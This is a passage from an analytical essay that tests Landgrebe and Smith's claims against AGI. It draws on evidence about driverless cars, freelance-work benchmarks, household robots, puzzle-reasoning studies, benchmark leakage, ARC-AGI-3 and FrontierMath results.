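In October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith still listed dialogue among the capacities they believe no program can reproduce. They object to rankings based on which chatbot's answers people prefer, because they think these measure how persuasive the answers are to typical users with typical questions, not performance in "sustained, consequential, multi-turn tasks".

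That fairly describes what the short tests leave out. Jones and Bergen's interrogators always wrote first, and each side could send only one message at a time, so the test hardly showed whether a machine can take the initiative. A test that met the 2019 standard might have strangers negotiate over a used car by video for several hours, with a machine playing the seller in half of the negotiations. If the buyers could not tell which sellers were machines, made equally good deals with machines and people, and never had to adjust how they spoke, the machine would have met all the conditions, which would be strong evidence of AGI according to the paper. In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith suggested a shorter test, perhaps unintentionally, when they wrote that nobody can engineer a machine that answers a heckler with a witty reply.

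Their 2021 prediction is harder to test. It allows a chatbot to succeed in the next conversation as long as it soon fails in another, in a way no human speaker does. Since "soon" has no limit, no number of successes could disprove the prediction. It would become testable if judges counted such failures per hundred hours of conversation, without knowing which speakers were machines. If the count were no higher for machines than for people, the prediction would be false.

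Landgrebe and Smith could still say that a machine with perfect results was only imitating conversation. But that would be a claim about understanding, and it would not show that machines will fail to cope with the human world.

### Driverless cars

In their 2022 book, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that self-driving cars need "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof", which "cannot be attained" where complex systems are involved. This claim means that no driverless car will meet the requirement, which is different from predicting that nobody will build one. Nobody has proved that a car will never hit anyone in open traffic, so the remaining question is whether a car needs such a proof.

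Rapaport answers that people are not perfect drivers either, and that driverless cars should be judged on whether they have fewer serious accidents in total. He also thinks they might avoid some of the accidents people have and introduce new kinds.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of September 2025, its cars had covered 127 million miles without a driver, mostly in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo found that they had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers on similar roads in the same areas, and about 80% fewer causing any injury. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, had earlier compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Human drivers would have caused about 78 claims for property damage and 26 for injuries, while Waymo's cars caused 9 and 2.

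The human figures include drunk and tired drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. But Landgrebe and Smith's definition of AGI requires only coping about as well as people do, so ordinary drivers are the right comparison.

These distances are too short to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have a chance of about e^(−*n*/100,000,000) of driving *n* miles without a fatal crash. For 300 million miles, this is e⁻³, or 5%. A company would therefore need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to be 95% confident that its cars had a lower rate of fatal crashes.

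Waymo also chooses where its cars drive and maps each area in detail beforehand. When a car's software has low confidence about what to do, it sends a question to staff, who answer but do not steer the car remotely. Nearly all the miles were on city streets in places with little snow. The figures are therefore little evidence of how the cars would perform on an unmapped mountain road in winter, which many people can drive.

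The cars have also failed in new ways, as Rapaport expected. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but so many sent confirmation requests to staff at once that replies were slow. Cars blocked junctions until the company suspended the service. That month Waymo also recalled its software because cars in Austin had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. Both failures fit Landgrebe and Smith's view that engineers can't list every situation in advance, but they don't outweigh the large reduction in injuries.

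In January 2026, a child in Santa Monica ran into the road from behind a parked car, in front of a Waymo, a case similar to Landgrebe and Smith's example of a child chasing a ball. According to the company, the car braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit the child, who had minor injuries. The car could react without having predicted this particular child.

### Paid projects

In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith also discussed what work an AGI could do. They wrote that in office work that involves no conversation, such as processing insurance claims, a machine would have to "exactly understand" its documents to make no more errors than people do. They gave no figure for how much paid work machines could do without such understanding.

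In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* to measure this. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, game design, video and data analysis. One project asked for an animated advertisement, and another for an interactive chart of survey results. Half the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. An AI agent receives the same written instructions and files as the freelancer did. Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

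The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Evaluators most often rejected work because it was poor or incomplete, for example a video that was far too short. Some agents delivered files that did not open, or drew the same house inconsistently from different angles. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, images, written reports and simple charts.

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2, running at a high effort setting, had succeeded on 41.3% of projects, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in about a year, but Fable 5.2 still did worse than the freelancer on nearly three in five projects.

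The index leaves out jobs that require talking to the client, working in a team or doing anything physical. It also does not measure how often a second freelancer would match the first, which would be a fairer standard than 100%. Within those limits, the result counts against Landgrebe and Smith's description of language models as narrow AI, because a single model now does professional work in many unrelated fields. They could reply that the model's success depends on how closely a project resembles its training data, but they would then have to show that its failures follow this pattern.

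Landgrebe and Smith's evidence about paid work comes from software. In October 2026 they wrote that AI-written code has such high error rates that it raises maintenance costs and too often causes outages, citing Amazon's outages in March 2026 as an example. But as with driving, AI has to be compared with people. Programmers' code also causes outages, and one company's outages do not show whether AI makes more mistakes than programmers do.

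### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Landgrebe and Smith's predictions have held up best for physical skill. They ruled out a machine with the general abilities of a crow or a rabbit. In October 2026 they also claimed that machines cannot acquire practical intelligence, the largely unconscious skill with which people handle things and move around, because "no pertinent training data could ever be made available".

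This is too strong, because engineers already collect such data. A person operates a robot's arms by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the movements of every joint. The operator does not need to be able to explain how to pick up a wet plate, because the recording contains the movements. The recording usually leaves out most of what the operator's own fingers would have felt, which may be why delicate tasks remain difficult.

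In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested a wheeled robot with two arms in homes where it had never been. The training data included recordings from about 100 other homes. The robot could spend 10 to 15 minutes tidying a kitchen or bedroom, putting dishes in the sink and clothes in a basket. It did nearly as well as a version that had trained in the test homes. But it couldn't manage some unfamiliar drawer handles, its arm could block its view of a spill it was supposed to wipe, and it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times.

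Other results from 2025 were weaker. In a contest with 50 long household chores in simulated homes, the winning program earned about 26% of the available credit. The company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot that October, but when a journalist tried it, a person controlled it remotely during every chore.

Tidying an unfamiliar kitchen does show an ability to cope with a new place, though the kitchen was much like those in the training data. A wild rabbit does much more, since it finds food, avoids foxes and raises young without an operator. Landgrebe and Smith also wrote in 2024 that nobody can engineer a machine to look after young children in a playground, and none of the robots in these tests would be safe to leave with a child.

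## Whether AI copes with problems unlike its training data

The robot that tidied unfamiliar kitchens might do much worse in a place very different from the homes in its training data. Landgrebe and Smith think all trained systems have this weakness. In their October 2026 paper, they predict that machines will fail to "cope with token sequences that are absent from their training material".

Landgrebe and Smith's claim that machines fail on problems that differ from their training data is false if taken literally. There are nearly 10³⁰ pairs of 15-digit numbers, while the largest collections of training text contain roughly 10¹⁴ tokens. Almost every such pair is therefore absent from the training text, yet a reasoning model can add the two numbers by writing out the steps. Landgrebe and Smith must mean problems that differ from the training data in some deeper way.

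### Interpolation and novelty

Critics often say that neural networks only interpolate, which means filling in the gaps between known examples. A shopkeeper who knows how much ice cream she sells at 20 and 30 degrees can interpolate to estimate her sales at 25. To estimate them at 45, she has to extrapolate, which is riskier.

When each example consists of many measurements, interpolation usually means that the new case is a weighted average of the training examples. In 2021 Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued that this almost never happens with realistic data. A weighted average must lie between the lowest and highest training values on every measurement. With 999 training examples, a new example from the same source has a 99.8% chance of falling within that range on any one measurement. With 10,000 independent measurements, its chance of falling within the range on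 all of them is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. The pixels of a photograph are not independent, but the researchers found much the same with real image collections.

A network that correctly labels a new photograph is already extrapolating by this definition. Saying that a network "only interpolates" can also mean that it only recombines familiar patterns, but this leaves unclear how unfamiliar a problem must be before the network fails. A sum with new numbers is less novel than a game whose rules the player has to discover, and an open research problem may need an idea nobody has had.

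People seem to draw on past experience when they face new situations, though Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain, unlike a machine, can respond to them "without any preparation". In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple video game with ladders, a key and monsters, then changed its appearance so that players could no longer recognise the objects. The rules stayed the same, but people needed more than 20 minutes to finish instead of about two. They had done well at the original game because they already knew what ladders and keys are for. It is therefore fairer to ask how much new experience a machine needs compared with a person than whether it can do without past experience.

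### Puzzles that grow

Landgrebe and Smith write that the failure of machines on new material is "already obvious" from one set of experiments. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave language models four puzzles that researchers can enlarge without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. In another puzzle, River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present.

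The Apple researchers tested the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini at two settings, and DeepSeek-R1 in two sizes. They also tested versions of Claude and DeepSeek that answer without long reasoning. Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and a simulator checked every move.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did about as well as the reasoning models, or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but past a certain size every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. As they approached the point of collapse, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting a correct procedure in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, made no difference.

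One comparison supports Landgrebe and Smith's view. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models' training data included few examples of River Crossing from the web.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote, according to the acknowledgements, argues that some of the failures were not failures of reasoning. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the models had scored zero on unsolvable puzzles. The comment also argues that the largest Towers of Hanoi puzzles needed longer answers than the models could write. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and Towers of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

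The main result holds despite these corrections. If each move takes about ten tokens, a 13-disk solution needs some 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit, but an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,600. With eight disks, the models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 of 255. They also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which is solvable.

However, the experiment is weak evidence about how AI copes with unfamiliar problems. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, and Shojaee and colleagues write that its solution is probably in the training data. A model that goes wrong at move 40 has failed to carry out a familiar procedure accurately. The paper also has no human results for comparison, and many people would make a mistake somewhere in a written list of 255 moves.

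Later experiments in 2025 gave mixed results. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that the length of the answer no longer mattered. The models still had trouble at around eight disks. When the researchers used only solvable versions of River Crossing, the models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs.

That November, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used language models to complete a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has a 36% chance of completing ten disks. The researchers therefore asked for one move at a time, collected several answers to each request, and accepted a move only when it led the alternatives by enough votes. They had supplied the procedure and divided up the work, so the result shows that a system built from language models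 can follow a long procedure exactly, but not that it can discover one.

Newer models still depend on writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does badly on sudoku and chess puzzles when it has to answer without this step. This is to be expected given the limits on a single forward pass.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that high benchmark scores are poor evidence of general ability, because the answers may have leaked into the training data. For instance, when researchers hid one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, some commercial models could guess it, which they could hardly have done without having seen the question before.

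SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from public software projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and automatic tests check the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features that it didn't mention.

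The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that o3 often failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. Their faults made the models look worse than they were, because the tests rejected correct solutions.

Leaks have the opposite effect, and OpenAI found signs of them in every model it checked. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of the original human solutions or problem descriptions. Gemini did so when given only a problem's ID number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

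Landgrebe and Smith point out that leading models scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it appeared, compared with over 70% for similar models on the older test. They rightly add that the new problems are also longer and harder. But OpenAI later also audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken, so the difference between the two scores is weak evidence of how well models handle unfamiliar code.

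Their other example is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. They quote *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh and colleagues, 2025), though their reference list mistakenly names an unrelated paper. The study found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and chance typically shifted each rating by 10 points, the highest-rated one would seem about 20 points better than it was. Closed models also appeared in more comparisons, which gave their companies more data on what visitors ask and prefer.

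This is a good reason to distrust small differences between chatbots in the Arena's rankings. It is much weaker evidence about whether any of them can handle an unfamiliar problem, which the Arena was not built to measure.

### The prediction about fresh tests

Landgrebe and Smith write that the faults in SWE-bench Verified do not show "that capability is absent", only that this test cannot establish that it is present. They also accept that models make measurable progress on tests that guard against leaks, though they call this progress more modest.

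They predict that if testers keep the test material out of training, renew it continually and prevent developers from optimising for it, the results will be evidence that machines will not become intelligent. Fixed tests cannot show how a system will handle new problems, just as a fixed set of old emails cannot show how a spam filter will deal with a new trick. Several groups already run tests that meet some of these conditions.

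### Games without instructions

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of one grid turning into another, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The best-known language models still scored about 5% in 2024. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model now scores 98.5% on the original test and 95% on its harder successor.

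The third version consists of simple video games without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the games use no language or outside knowledge, only "core knowledge", the basic expectations people share about things such as objects and space. This makes the comparison with people fairer, because neither side can rely on knowing what a key is for. People can solve all of the games, though individual players didn't necessarily solve every one.

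When the test appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, as The Decoder reported. Six months later, Astra scored 99.9% on games that the foundation had not published. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the score depends heavily on the program that connects the model to the game. Astra's best score was 62.7% with a standard program, which lets the model keep only the notes it writes. It reached 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves.

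The test also measures how quickly a player learns. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they needed for each level. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median counts only people who finished the level. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it succeeded.

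Astra cost far more than a person. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, while the foundation paid people $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. The cost of Astra's run would have covered nearly 1,500 human attempts before bonuses.

One game begins as a maze and later adds guards and moving patrols. In a separate experiment where Astra could write and run code, it first wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then added rules for fighting the guards, and then a model of how the patrols move. It also checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. The first of Landgrebe and Smith's seven properties is that new kinds of element keep appearing, and in this game Astra revised its model when they did.

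The scores before and after Astra are not perfectly comparable. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that, after the launch, the foundation stopped comparing each AI with the second-best human player and began comparing it with more typical play, which is easier to match. Developers can also practise on the 25 published games and invent similar ones, so the hidden games are new to the model but of a familiar type. Every game also has fixed rules and a definite goal. ARC Prize says that the test does not represent the open-endedness of the real world and that Astra's score does not prove it is an AGI.

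### Unpublished mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems that professional mathematicians wrote for testing AI. Each has an answer that a computer can check, and Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, keeps all but two of them private. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a forecasting question from launch day in July 2025, gives the best score at the time as 6.25%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* report later records, and OpenAI reports Astra's 97.6%. In numbers of private problems solved, the scores are:

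| Date | Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 3 of 48 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 6 of 48 |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 of 48 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 40 of 41 |

According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven in June 2026 because of errors. These errors probably lowered earlier scores, so part of the rise comes from the corrections.

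A leak could also explain a high score, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 private problems. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. Training on the visible problems should have produced the opposite pattern, though with so few problems the difference could easily be chance. Astra missed only one problem, so it solved at least all but one of those OpenAI had never seen. Anthropic has no such access, and its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%.

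Models that solve private problems may still depend on known methods, because the people who wrote the problems could already solve them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) instead uses 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that nobody had settled by August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

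Astra settled two of the 68, and four other models settled none. In further attempts with larger budgets, totalling over $220,000, Astra settled three more. One was a question Erdős asked in 1931 about sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4, 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can fall below any given fraction of 2ⁿ.

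No model could have copied these solutions, because they did not exist yet. The solutions may still combine known techniques, and Adamczewski and Bloom note that it can take experts a long time to judge whether a proof contains an important new idea. Mathematicians had worked on most of these problems for decades without solving them, so a score of 3% isn't a failure compared with people. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them in OpenAI's October release of proofs.

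### How the prediction stands

Astra had already scored almost perfectly on two tests with hidden problems when Landgrebe and Smith published their prediction on 9 October 2026. Those results are evidence against the claim that models fail whenever the material is missing from their training data. A computer security test suggests that models still do worse on new material, and the two earlier results don't rule this out.

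ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models might have read about the older flaws, so it built a second version using flaws from June to August 2026. Astra scored 100% on the original version and 39% on the new one. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, but such large drops make it likely that familiarity with the older flaws had raised scores on the original version. Still, Astra scored seven times as high as its predecessor on the new flaws, and it found two flaws that nobody had reported.

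Landgrebe and Smith's best reply to the later results would be that only scores on a brand-new test matter, since developers start optimising for a test as soon as it appears. Models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it was new. But those were the models of March 2026, and their scores don't show how Astra would do on an entirely new kind of test. To find out, testers would have to invent one after a model's training had ended, and give it to the model and to people at the same time.

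Landgrebe and Smith's prediction would need to be more exact, because they do not specify how unfamiliar the material must be, how badly machines must do or by when. Whenever a machine passes a test, a defender could therefore say that the test was too close to its training data. Landgrebe and Smith could prevent this by naming some tasks in advance, preferably ones without the fixed rules and definite goals of ARC-AGI-3. Freelance projects are closer to such tasks, and the best agent still does worse than the human professional on most of them.
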